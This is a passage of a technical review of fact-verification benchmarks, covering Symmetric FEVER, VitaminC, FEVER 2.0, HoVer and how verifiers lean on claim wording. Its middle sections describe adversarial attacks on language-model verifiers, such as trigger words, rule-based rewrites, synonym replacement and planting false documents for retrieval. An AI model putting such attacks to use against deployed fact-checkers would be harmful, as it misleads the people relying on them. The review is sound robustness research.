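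Schmaltz and Beam break the result down further for their own verifier, a BERT model with added layers for matching claims to stored text. It scored 60.8% on all 717 pairs, 81.6% on the 239 that combine a new claim with the original evidence, and 50.4% on the 478 with rewritten evidence. They describe the last score as essentially no better than chance.

Here too, a model that ignored the evidence would do far worse than chance. If it labels 81.6% of the new claims correctly with the old evidence, it must label the same 81.6% incorrectly with the new evidence. It would also get the old claims wrong with the new evidence nearly as often as it gets them right on FEVER, where this verifier scored 92.6%. Its overall accuracy on the pairs with rewritten evidence would therefore be about 13%. The verifier scored 50.4%, far above that but far below its usual accuracy, so the rewritten sentences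 often changed its answer but also often failed to.

Schmaltz and Beam suggest two reasons why the rewritten evidence is hard. Some of it changes the kind of thing the subject is, for example from a television programme to a music album, which conflicts with facts BERT stored during training. Rewriting a single sentence can also make it unlike normal Wikipedia text. They found some support for this by letting the verifier abstain on inputs unlike its training data. It then answered only 43% of the pairs with rewritten evidence, but got 66.2% of those right. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from odd evidence and not from cues in the claim.

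### Two versions of the same test

Schuster and colleagues later released a second version with new cases. The first version was too small to split, but they divided this one into 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs so researchers could tune models on one part and test on the other.

The new version is also easier. In tests by Utama and colleagues, the same BERT models scored 57.9% on version 1 and 64.4% on version 2. Schmaltz and Beam attribute the higher scores to unmodified FEVER pairs in the version 2 test set. But *ProoFVer* (2021), which tests a verifier that builds logical proofs, describes all 1,420 pairs as counterfactual.

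The numbers favour Schmaltz and Beam. Both halves of version 2 divide evenly by four, as they would if each group included its original. And if BERT scores 57.9% on three new pairs and 85.8%, its FEVER accuracy, on each original, its average over all four should be

$$\frac{3 \times 57.9 + 85.8}{4} \approx 64.9\%,$$

which is close to the 64.4% that Utama and colleagues measured. If this is right, a claim-only classifier scores 50% on version 2 and between 33% and 50% on version 1. A paper that reports 64% on version 2 has then made no progress over one that reports 58% on version 1. Many papers just write "Symmetric FEVER", so it's worth checking the number of examples before comparing scores.

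### VitaminC: contrasting evidence from Wikipedia's own edits

The symmetric set is small, and its authors had to make up the contrary evidence. Wikipedia's edit history contains contrary evidence that nobody wrote for a test. When an editor updates a fact, the sentences before and after the edit are nearly identical, yet one may support a claim that the other refutes. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a much larger dataset, VitaminC, from such edits. (The C stands for "contrastive".)

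"Get Your Vitamin C!" collected up to 500 recent revisions of each of the 5,000 most viewed English Wikipedia articles, the articles these referred to, and every article used in FEVER. It added all COVID-19 articles in May 2020. This gave about 200 million revisions, most of which only fix grammar, wording or formatting. A BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact, and human annotators confirmed a factual change in 107,056 of them.

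For each confirmed edit, annotators wrote two claims where they could. The old sentence had to support the first claim and refute the second, and the new sentence had to do the reverse. For example, when an edit raised the Toyota Prius's total sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, annotators wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above it. Where they could not produce an outright contradiction, they used the label NEI (not enough information). For edits that only added or removed information, they wrote a single claim.

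The annotators were also told not to copy exact phrases and values from the evidence. Otherwise, the claim and evidence would share more words in supporting pairs than in refuting ones, and a model could pick the label by counting shared words.

This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Real edits mostly concern figures and other facts that change often, so Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay added 163,180 synthetic pairs, made from FEVER by the same method as the symmetric test set. The dataset has 488,904 pairs in total.

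In the test set, 17,306 of the real pairs are labeled SUPPORTS and 17,175 are labeled REFUTES or NEI, as one would expect if nearly every claim appears once with a sentence that supports it and once with a sentence that doesn't. In that case, a claim-only classifier can't score much above the 50.2% it would get by always answering SUPPORTS.

### What training on VitaminC changes

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained ALBERT, a variant of BERT with fewer parameters, in two sizes and on several combinations of data. They gave it the evidence directly, so retrieval errors could not affect the results. The last column of the table shows how often the model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when they replaced the evidence with contrasting evidence. A model that ignored the evidence would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%.

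| Model | Training data | VitaminC, real | VitaminC, synthetic | FEVER | Symmetric | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | FEVER | 54.8% | 79.2% | 95.1% | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| ALBERT-base | VitaminC | 86.2% | 89.8% | 74.6% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| ALBERT-base | both | 86.3% | 91.1% | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER | 58.6% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 87.1% | 64.6% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | VitaminC | 88.6% | 93.8% | 76.0% | 94.8% | 89.6% |
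| ALBERT-xlarge | both | 88.9% | 94.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 90.9% |

The smaller model scored 95.1% on FEVER after training on FEVER alone, but on real edits it was less than 5 points better than a rule that always answers SUPPORTS. Reliance on the claim is probably not the only cause. Many of the edits require comparing numbers, and the NEI pairs are also harder. The training data paired FEVER's NEI claims with random sentences from related articles. In VitaminC, the NEI evidence is one version of an edited sentence, and the other version supports or refutes the claim. A model that uses the evidence but was not trained on such cases would also lose accuracy.

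This objection applies less to the synthetic pairs and the last column, since both start from FEVER claims. There the smaller model gave the same verdict for about 44% of the claims even when the changed evidence contradicted it.

ALBERT did much better on the symmetric set than the earlier models. With ordinary FEVER training, the smaller ALBERT scored 81.2%, compared with 64.4% for BERT on the easier version of the test. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay say that ALBERT's smaller number of parameters makes it more robust, and the larger ALBERT was more robust still. So whether accuracy falls to 58% depends on the model as well as on FEVER training.

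Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the share of changed verdicts from 55.5% to 85.9% for the smaller model and from 64.6% to 90.9% for the larger one, which lost only 0.4 points on FEVER. The improvement doesn't seem to come from the extra volume of data, because when Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay fixed the training set at 100,000 SUPPORTS and REFUTES examples and varied only the share from VitaminC, accuracy on the symmetric set rose with that share. Adding MultiNLI, the inference dataset with varied text, to FEVER instead raised the larger model's share of changed verdicts only to 70.4%.

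The gain on the symmetric set should be discounted somewhat, because a third of VitaminC consists of pairs made by the same method, so its training data includes examples in the test's format. A fairer test uses claims that competitors wrote to make FEVER-trained systems fail. On these claims, the larger model's score rose from 72.6% to 80.9% with training on both datasets, and to 82.5% with VitaminC alone.

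VitaminC does not replace FEVER, however. Models trained only on VitaminC scored about 75% on FEVER, 20 points below those trained on FEVER. Some of that gap may arise because models trained on FEVER learn to use its cues, but the difference between the two datasets' NEI pairs could also explain it.

Researchers still train and test models on VitaminC. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 88.76% on VitaminC, about the same as the best ALBERT model scored on real edits. Their own system retrieves evidence, generates several candidate answers with a language model trained on VitaminC, and picks one with a separate inference model. It scored 99.78% on VitaminC and 84.71% on FEVER.

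The 99.78% score is hard to trust. Dixit and Pandey write that they built their training data from all splits of VitaminC, which would include the test split, and the score is also higher than one would expect given the usual rate of disagreement over labels. On FEVER, the full system scored 10 points higher than the same language model on its own, which scored 74.54%, but that gain combines the effects of training, retrieval and answer selection, so it can't be credited to contrastive data.

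### An evidence swap with GPT-2

Another recent swap test uses FEVER's own evidence. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 50,000 FEVER examples. The input was the evidence followed by the claim, and GPT-2 had to produce the label. They also attached an extra classifier, a single linear layer that predicts the label from GPT-2's internal states, averaged over a chosen part of the text. Then they kept the claim, swapped the evidence, and recorded whether this extra classifier switched to the label belonging to the new evidence or kept the original one:

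| States used by the extra classifier | Accuracy on FEVER | Followed the swapped evidence | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 44% | 46% | 23% |
| Claim only | 84% | 34% | 46% |
| Whole sequence | 84% | 34% | 45% |

In the remaining cases, the classifier chose the third label. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the evidence-only version is sensitive to evidence but less accurate, while the other two rely on the claim.

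The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the evidence comes first, so its internal states for the evidence contain no information about the claim. A classifier that uses only those states cannot compare the evidence with the claim, so it can only guess the label from the evidence passage. When the passage changes, its guess changes too. It followed the new evidence 46% of the time, which is about what one would expect from its ordinary accuracy of 44%.

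The other two rows are more relevant to verification, since the states for the claim can carry information about both texts. In those rows, predictions matched the original label more often than the swapped one. But the swapped label seems to be the one the new passage had when paired with its own claim. If the passage came from an unrelated example, the right answer for the old claim would usually be NEI, so a good verifier would often predict neither label.

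In a second run, a small network trained from scratch scored 99% on FEVER with the whole-sequence classifier, 10 points above Thorne and Vlachos's RoBERTa model, which was given evidence. A score that high from such a small network suggests that information about the label leaked into the averaged states. The changed verdicts in VitaminC are a more reliable sign of how verifiers respond to a swap, because its annotators wrote each replacement so that the correct label would change.

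### What a minimal pair adds

Two examples with the same claim, nearly the same evidence and different labels form a *minimal pair*. Minimal pairs test the verifier itself, unlike a claim-only score, which describes the dataset. A verifier that labels both examples correctly can't have relied on the claim alone.

Average accuracy even gives a minimum for how often this happens. Let $A$ be the accuracy over all pairs, $b$ the share of claims that a verifier labels correctly with both pieces of evidence, and $n$ the share that it gets wrong both times. The remaining claims, a share of $1-b-n$, contribute one right answer out of two, so

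$$A = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b - n), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad b = 2A - 1 + n \;\ge\; 2A - 1.$$

NSMN is counted as correct on all 239 original pairs and labelled 58.7% of the 717 new pairs correctly. Its accuracy over the full symmetric set is therefore 69%, which means it labelled at least 38% of the claims correctly with both evidence sentences. On VitaminC's real edits, the same minimum for the larger ALBERT model is about 17% after training on FEVER alone and 78% after training on both FEVER and VitaminC.

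These minimums do not measure skill, since a model that guessed by coin flip would get both examples right for a quarter of the claims. Success on a minimal pair also does not prove that the verifier compared the texts as intended. A model that answers SUPPORTS whenever the claim and evidence share enough words would also get some pairs right, although VitaminC's annotators tried to block this shortcut by rephrasing.

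Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A verifier that gives the same label twice may have relied on a cue in the claim or a stored fact, or it may have misinterpreted one of the two sentences. A verifier that gets both examples wrong, with a different label each time, responded to the evidence, but incorrectly. Both patterns lower the average, but only the first is expected from a model that ignores the evidence. Reporting results claim by claim distinguishes the two patterns, as VitaminC's count of changed verdicts partly does.

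## What did claims written to fool FEVER systems show?

The symmetric test set and VitaminC pair claims with contrasting evidence. Researchers have also left Wikipedia unchanged and written new claims, usually called *adversarial* claims, that FEVER systems were likely to get wrong. Most of this work dates from 2019. It usually tests the whole pipeline, so a wrong answer can come from a cue in the claim, missing evidence, or a kind of reasoning that FEVER's training claims never required.

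### Rewriting claims by rule

In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) suspected that FEVER's annotators had kept reusing a few sentence patterns. They counted word pairs in the training claims, found frequent ones such as "is a", "was born" and "directed by", and wrote 65 rules that reword claims that follow common patterns. The evidence stays the same, and the rule determines the new label.

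For example, FEVER contains the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The label is REFUTES, because according to Wikipedia Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it. The three kinds of rule would change the claim roughly like this:

| Kind of rule | Rules | New claim | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 23 | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt. | REFUTES |
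| Simple negation | 19 | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | SUPPORTS |
| Complex negation (negates and rephrases) | 23 | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | SUPPORTS |

The rules matched 2,708 development claims and turned them into 29,495 new ones. Thorne and Vlachos ran these through the four best systems from the 2018 competition (NSMN, HexaF, Athene and Papelo). They also tested two verifiers separately with gold evidence. The table gives label accuracy on the original claims and then on the rewritten ones:

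| System | Meaning kept | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, gold evidence | 88.7% → 76.8% | 89.0% → 57.0% | 88.5% → 48.9% |
| ESIM, gold evidence | 88.3% → 72.1% | 88.7% → 57.9% | 86.5% → 53.9% |
| NSMN | 71.9% → 51.2% | 75.5% → 53.7% | 75.2% → 44.5% |
| HexaF | 78.2% → 56.8% | 82.2% → 56.6% | 82.4% → 50.0% |
| Athene | 68.6% → 40.3% | 71.5% → 57.0% | 71.2% → 53.0% |
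| Papelo | 74.0% → 58.6% | 68.5% → 42.9% | 69.3% → 30.0% |

Failed retrieval explains little of this. The first two rows involve no retrieval, and NSMN, HexaF and Athene still found nearly as much of the gold evidence as before (the share fell by at most 6 percentage points). Their searches rely largely on keywords, which the rules mostly leave unchanged. The exception is Papelo, which selects sentences with a trained classifier. Its share fell from 69% to 48%.

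Athene also labelled most of the new claims SUPPORTS, while Papelo labelled most of them NEI (not enough info). Defaulting to NEI lowers Papelo's score on negated claims, which are never NEI, but helps it on a test with balanced labels because NEI answers need no evidence.

The negated claims are the most relevant to give-away phrases, because "not" is associated with REFUTES in FEVER's training claims. Negating a true claim gives a REFUTES claim that fits this pattern, but negating a false claim gives a SUPPORTS claim that breaks it. A model that answered REFUTES to every negated claim would therefore be right about half the time, assuming the rules matched similar numbers of true and false claims. A model that overlooked the negation would repeat its original verdict, so it would be right on at most the roughly 11% of claims that it originally got wrong.

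With gold evidence, the two verifiers labelled 57% and 58% of the simple negations correctly. One would expect such scores either from a model that mostly reacts to the word "not" or from one that understands some negations and overlooks others. Thorne and Vlachos lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that the models depend on how many words the claim and the evidence share, which a negation hardly changes. The published scores combine negated true claims with negated false claims. Separate scores would help to settle the question, because a reaction to "not" should produce a large gap between them.

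The rules that preserve a claim's meaning add no negation, so negation words, the strongest cues, can't explain the 12- and 16-point falls with gold evidence. Those falls show that verdicts depend on phrasing, but they don't prove that the models rely on shortcuts, because unfamiliar phrasing can also confuse a model that compares the claim with the evidence.

### Potency and resilience

Automatic rewriting sometimes produces nonsense. One rule turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". Failing on such a claim doesn't reveal a weakness in the system. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that account for the quality of the claims.

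Let $f(s,a)$ be the FEVER score of system $s$ on the claims from attack $a$, as a number between 0 and 1. Let $c_a$ be the attack's *correctness rate*, the share of its claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within FEVER's guidelines. *Potency* measures how badly an attack hurts a set of systems $S$, and *resilience* measures how well a system holds up against a set of attacks $A$:

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\bigl(1-f(s,a)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a\in A} c_a\, f(s,a)}{\sum_{a\in A} c_a}$$

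Without $c_a$, the easiest way to get a high potency would be to submit mislabeled claims, since even a perfect system would fail on them. For the same reason, an attack made up mostly of malformed claims should lower a system's resilience only slightly.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Raw potency is the potency before multiplying by $c_a$:

| Attack | Correctness rate | System 1 | System 2 | Raw potency | Potency |
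|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Attack B causes more errors, but attack A has the higher potency because most of B's claims are faulty. System 1 has the better plain average, 0.45 against 0.40, but system 2 has the higher resilience because most of its failures were on attack B. System 1's resilience is $(0.9\times0.5+0.4\times0.4)/1.3\approx0.47$, and system 2's is $(0.9\times0.7+0.4\times0.1)/1.3\approx0.52$.

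In the real comparison, Thorne and colleagues tested the hand-written rules (now 61 of them) against two automatic methods. One searches for small word replacements that change a model's verdict while supposedly preserving the meaning. The other swaps in synonyms and then translates the claim into another language and back. They estimated correctness from about 100 claims per method:

| Attack | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
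|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unmodified FEVER claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Automatic replacements, best version | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

Synonyms and back-translation caused the most errors, but only a third of the resulting claims were correct. The automatic replacements often changed a claim's meaning by turning "a" into "the" or deleting "only". A perfect system that failed on all the faulty claims would produce a raw potency of 66%, so the observed 65.6% is almost no evidence about the systems.

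Both scores, however, include errors that the systems would have made anyway, so neither measures the damage done by the adversarial claims. Unmodified FEVER claims already have a raw potency of 44.8%, so the hand-written rules added about 18 points. Papelo was the most resilient system, scoring 58.7%, slightly above its ordinary FEVER score of 57.0%, while NSMN scored 51.1%. Papelo's tendency to answer NEI probably helped, because the test was balanced.

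### The FEVER 2.0 competition

The organisers of the first competition ran a second one in 2019 that added attackers. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes its three phases. First, "builders" submitted systems trained on FEVER. Next, "breakers", who could try small samples on the systems beforehand, each submitted up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. The organisers checked the claims by hand, released half, and kept the rest as a blind test. Finally, "fixers" used the released half to improve a system.

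Eight systems took part: the four from 2018 that Thorne and Vlachos had attacked, the original FEVER baseline, and three new systems (DOMLIN, CUNLP and GPLSI).

| System | FEVER score, ordinary test | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| HexaF | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| NSMN | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
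| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

About a third of the claims were NEI, so a system that always answered NEI would have had a resilience of roughly 33%. Only three of the eight systems did better. Among the stronger systems, the ordinary FEVER score predicted resilience poorly. Papelo had the highest resilience, even though its ordinary score was the lowest of any system except the baseline.

Five adversaries took part, including the organisers' own rule-based rewrites. The other four were teams:

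| Adversary | Claims in blind test | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 501 | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg (Kim and Allan) | 102 | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 82.33% | 49.68% |

The fifth set of claims, from the Papelo team, reached a potency of 64.79%, but it contained only "not enough info" (NEI) claims, so the organisers left it out of the resilience scores. TMLab used GPT-2 to write claims from two linked Wikipedia pages, and people then added labels and evidence. TMLab's claims had the highest potency, although there were few of them.

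CUNLP, from Columbia University, was the only team to enter the third phase. Its repairs raised its system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61% and its ordinary FEVER score from 67.08% to 68.80%. The test favored the repaired system, because CUNLP had designed the improvements around its own attack types, which made up over 40% of the blind test. Even so, the repaired system stayed slightly below Papelo.

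### Six kinds of difficult claim

Kim and Allan, in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, explain what they had submitted. They reasoned that claims based on randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences would mostly be alike, so they looked for exceptions:

| Type | Example | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| EntityLess | No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents. | The evidence is on Harvard's page, but the claim does not name Harvard. |
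| EntityLinking | Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer. | One sentence on the reserve's page calls the animal by another name, barasingha. |
| SubsetNum | The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh. | The evidence gives the area of Nerva's province, which is smaller than Madhya Pradesh. |
| Controversy | September Dossier revealed the fact that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme. | The page repeats the allegation, then says that it proved false. |
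| NotClear | In 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved Droz-Farny line theorem. | The page says it is unclear whether he had a proof. |
| FiniteSet | Since 1960, no person was executed for his crime in Republic of Ireland. | The page describes the country's last execution, which rules out later ones. |

On average, the systems got both the label and the evidence right for only about 20% of the claims. The 203 claims included 100 area comparisons of the SubsetNum type and 30 ordinary NEI claims that Kim and Allan had added to balance the labels. In the competition report by Thorne and colleagues, the systems averaged 76% on 18 such NEI claims. At that rate, the ordinary claims would account for about half of the systems' successes, and the systems would have solved hardly any of the difficult claims.

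But many of the difficult claims were faulty. In the half for which Kim and Allan list the judgements, annotators rejected 17 of the 20 NotClear claims, mostly because they disagreed that the label should be NEI. The FiniteSet example above is labelled REFUTES, but its evidence dates the last execution to 1954, which supports the claim. Annotators accepted 36 area comparisons but no more than four claims of any other difficult type, so the results are some evidence about area comparisons and very little about the other types.

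Kim and Allan also tested seven systems on five claims while developing their attack. The old baseline got four of the five labels right, more than any newer system. Only one of the 35 answers had both the correct label and the correct evidence, so most of the correct labels came from luck or from something other than the intended evidence.

### Conjunctions, additions, dates and ambiguous names

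The Columbia team described its claims and its repaired system in more detail a year later. Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *DeSePtion*, wrote 1,000 claims, mostly by altering ones from FEVER's development set. Some need evidence from several pages, which is a separate topic. The others fall into five types:

- *Conjunctions* join two claims about the same subject, such as "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author". The combined claim is REFUTES if either half is, and SUPPORTS only if both halves are.
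- *Unverifiable additions* insert a detail that Wikipedia does not settle, which makes the label NEI. "Taran Killam is an actor" becomes "Taran Killam is a stage actor".
- *Date changes* replace a date like "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005" or "in the first decade of the 21st century".
- *Ambiguous names* concern people or things that share a name with others. One example starts from a claim about the actor Patrick Stewart and uses another page that Wikipedia lists under the same name.
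- *Word substitutions* replace words with near-synonyms, such as "leader" with "chief", chosen by an algorithm to mislead a trained verifier.

Hidey and colleagues compared an earlier version of their system with an improved one. The improved system ranks candidate pages with a neural network, picks evidence sentences one at a time, and predicts a label after each sentence. It also has hand-written rules for dates. The results below are for the released half of the claims:

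| Claim type | Label accuracy | Gold evidence found | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 16.95% → 40.68% | 92.0% → 92.0% | 16.95% → 40.68% |
| Unverifiable additions | 48.0% → 80.0% | none needed | 48.0% → 80.0% |
| Date changes | 30.99% → 53.52% | 79.59% → 79.59% | 27.46% → 42.25% |
| Ambiguous names | 70.83% → 79.17% | 62.5% → 79.17% | 58.33% → 70.83% |
| Word substitutions | 33.33% → 29.76% | 65.71% → 75.71% | 25.0% → 26.19% |

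These are small samples. The conjunction scores, for instance, correspond to 10 and then 24 correct answers out of 59.

A score of 16.95% is well below chance, so the earlier system was repeating the same mistake. The team's conjunctions were all labeled REFUTES or NEI. A system that found support for one half of a conjunction and ignored the other would answer SUPPORTS and be wrong every time. That would explain why the earlier system found 92% of the evidence but mislabeled most of the claims.

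Hidey and colleagues attribute the improvement on conjunctions and additions to predicting a label after each sentence. But the system may simply have answered NEI more often, which would also have improved its results on both, because all the additions and more than half of the conjunctions have the label NEI. Scores for each label would show which explanation is right.

Given "3 years after 2009", the date rules compute 2012 and compare it with the date in the evidence. When Hidey and colleagues removed these rules, accuracy over all of the released half of the competition data fell from 48.13% to 45.14%, while the share of evidence found stayed the same. The neural network had the necessary sentences but could not do the calculation.

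### Sorting the failures by cause

If a claim-wording shortcut causes the wrong label, a phrase in the claim should mislead the system even when it has the right evidence and checking the claim takes no unusual skill. Few of the adversarial claims meet these conditions.

Systems failed on some claims because they did not find the evidence. This happened with ambiguous names, where accuracy rose along with the share of evidence found, and EntityLess claims were designed to cause the same failure. The FEVER score alone is not enough to identify this cause. In the competition, the eight systems averaged 16% label accuracy on area comparisons and a FEVER score of zero, so every correct label came without complete evidence. But the wrong labels, 84% of the total, could have come from missing evidence, from the inability to compare areas, or from both.

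Other claims required skills that FEVER's training data barely covers. FEVER claims are supposed to state a single fact, so a verifier trained on them gets little practice in checking both halves of a conjunction. About 18% of FEVER's development claims contain a date, according to Hidey and colleagues, but checking "in 2001" usually means finding the same year in the evidence. Checking "4 years before 2005" requires subtraction. A verifier could therefore fail on these claims even if it didn't rely on give-away phrases.

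Of the three causes, only misleading phrases are direct evidence of a claim-wording shortcut. The negated rewrites may also be evidence of one, especially with gold evidence, but their pooled scores don't isolate the effect of "not". The evidence from word substitutions is also unclear. Accuracy on them did not improve when the system found more evidence, which suggests the problem is in the verifier, but an altered word may also be unfamiliar or subtly change the meaning.

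A later attack, which provides a better test, adds *triggers* to claims. These are words that tend to push a model towards a particular label. Liu and colleagues note that the attack is especially good at turning SUPPORTS verdicts into REFUTES, the label with FEVER's strongest cues. In their VitaminC experiments, Schuster and colleagues tested two sizes of ALBERT on 186 FEVER claims rewritten to contain triggers. The smaller model scored 3.3% after training on FEVER, but 68.8% after training on the inference dataset MultiNLI. The larger model scored 32.8% and 72.6%.

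On ordinary FEVER claims, the smaller model scored 95.1% after training on FEVER but 65.7% after training on MultiNLI, which is less suited to the task. On claims containing trigger words, MultiNLI training gave better results than FEVER training, so FEVER training itself seems to have taught the models to react to these words. However, the set of trigger claims is tiny, and Schuster and colleagues warn that some of the claims look unnatural and that scores on the set vary a lot.

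### Which claims make up Adversarial FEVER?

Later papers often report a score on "adversarial FEVER", but they do not all mean the same claims:

| Set | Contents | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER 2.0, released half | organisers' rewrites and participants' claims | all three | 1,174 |
| FEVER 2.0, blind half | organisers' rewrites and participants' claims | all three | 1,180 |
| "Adversarial" in the VitaminC experiments | competition claims with gold evidence | SUPPORTS and REFUTES | 766 |
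| "FEVER-adv" in the survey by Liu and colleagues | rule-based, replacement and paraphrase attacks from before the competition | all three | samples of 1,000 per attack |

The version that most people can download is the released half. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"* gives its size as 1,174 claims, and Hugging Face's loading code takes them from the file meant for the fixers. (The card also lists 2,384 examples, probably because a claim takes up one row for each piece of evidence.)

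In this report, when Adversarial FEVER is used to test later models, the name refers to a set of 766 claims. Schuster and colleagues describe the set as all the participants' SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims, with gold evidence. The count comes from *ProoFVer*, which uses the same subset. It is close to two thirds of the 1,174 claims in the released half, so the set may be the SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims from that half. If so, it also includes the organisers' rewrites, and the rewrites and Columbia claims together make up most of it.

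Models are given the gold evidence, so claims that were hard only because their evidence was hard to find become much easier. Low scores on this set therefore come from misleading phrases, missing skills or faulty claims, and a single average doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The adversarial claims also contain cues, because nobody balanced their phrases across labels, as was done for the symmetric test set. Among the Columbia claims, those with date changes are labelled REFUTES 129 times and SUPPORTS 49 times, those with conjunctions are never labelled SUPPORTS, and those with ambiguous names always are. A model trained on some of these claims could learn the usual label for each type and do better on the rest without learning to reason about dates or conjunctions. This could have helped *ProoFVer*, which scored 82.79% on the 766 claims after extra training on 2,100 other adversarial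 claims from the organisers and participants.

### Attacks since the competition

By 2025, Liu and colleagues had counted 53 kinds of attack on fact-checking systems: 38 alter or invent claims, 13 alter or invent evidence, and two create new pairs of claim and evidence. Newer attacks on claims include misspellings, look-alike characters and informal language. In one game, people compete to write difficult but plausible claims. Recent work has extended such tests to large language models. Attacks on evidence now include planting false documents where a system will search.

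Language models can also write some of these claims. GPT-4 generated a Chinese counterpart of the symmetric test set, and a strong Chinese model scored 57.84% on it, down from 86.69% on the ordinary data.

Liu and colleagues found that existing defences address only 13 of the 53 attacks. They also found no common benchmark with fixed models, scores and limits on how much an attack may change the input, so resilience figures from different papers can rarely be compared.

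The survey also shows how easily retrieval failures can be confused with reliance on shallow heuristics. Liu and colleagues conclude that many models rely on such heuristics, based on several attacks, including one that rewrites claims in conversational language. But for conversational claims, they report an effect on retrieval, with the share of relevant pages that one search method found falling from 90% to 72.2%. A verifier cannot use evidence that it never receives, so this result doesn't show whether it would have relied on the claim's wording.

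## Do claims that need several pieces of evidence prevent shortcuts?

Most FEVER claims can be checked against one sentence of evidence, so a verifier can judge many of them correctly by matching a few words. A natural remedy is to write *multi-hop* claims, whose evidence comes from several articles (each step of evidence is a *hop*). If a claim identifies a person by an achievement instead of a name, a verifier has to work out who the person is before checking the rest, and no sentence in the evidence will look much like the claim.

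Requiring several pieces of evidence should make word matching harder. It's less clear why it should stop a model from guessing the label from the claim alone, since a long claim can contain cues such as "did not" as easily as a short one.

Even word matching was hard to prevent in question answering, where multi-hop datasets first appeared. Crowd workers wrote the roughly 113,000 questions in HotpotQA so that each would require two Wikipedia articles. One question is what title the football statistics body IFFHS gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then look up his title, World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one of the ten passages supplied with the question mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer without knowing who the father is.

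In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) sampled 50 questions that link two articles through a shared person or thing, and found this kind of shortcut in 26 of them. They then added passages in which the shortcut led to a wrong answer, without changing the right answer to the full question. A standard model's share of exactly right answers fell from 42.3% to 26.7%.

### How HoVer adds a hop

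Both researchers went on to help build HoVer (2020), a set of 26,171 claims that need evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. Jiang and colleagues started from HotpotQA, and crowd workers turned each question and its answer into a two-hop claim. To add a hop, a worker took a named entity in the claim and replaced it with a description based on another article that mentions it. A second replacement produced a four-hop claim:

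| Hops | Claim, shortened | Article added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Patrick Carpentier races a Ford Fusion, a car that dates from model year 2006. | |
| 3 | The 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year races a Ford Fusion, a car that dates from model year 2006. | 1997 CART season |
| 4 | The 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year races the same model as Trevor Bayne, a car that dates from model year 2006. | Trevor Bayne |

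The three-hop claim still needs the article on Carpentier but no longer names him, so a keyword search has few words to match. Among supported claims, the top 100 keyword search results included every needed article for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 16% of four-hop claims. The extra hops therefore made evidence harder to find, as Jiang and colleagues intended.

Better search methods have since recovered much of the loss. *Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) searches in rounds and adds the facts from each round to the next query. One HoVer claim is that the most valuable player (MVP) of a game umpired by Red Flaherty entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. Baleen first finds that Flaherty umpired the 1965 World Series, then that Sandy Koufax was its MVP, and then looks up Koufax. Its retrieval accuracy on HoVer exceeds 90% when it can return 100 passages.

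HoVer's unsupported claims are altered versions of its supported ones, as in FEVER. Workers made claims more specific or more general, or negated them, and software swapped in other names. BERT also replaced single words, because people tended to reuse a small vocabulary. Because negation words predict REFUTES in FEVER, Jiang and colleagues kept only some of the negated claims, all of them two-hop. Of these, 60% contain no explicit negation word and express the negation in other ways, such as changing a "true" creature to an "imaginary" one.

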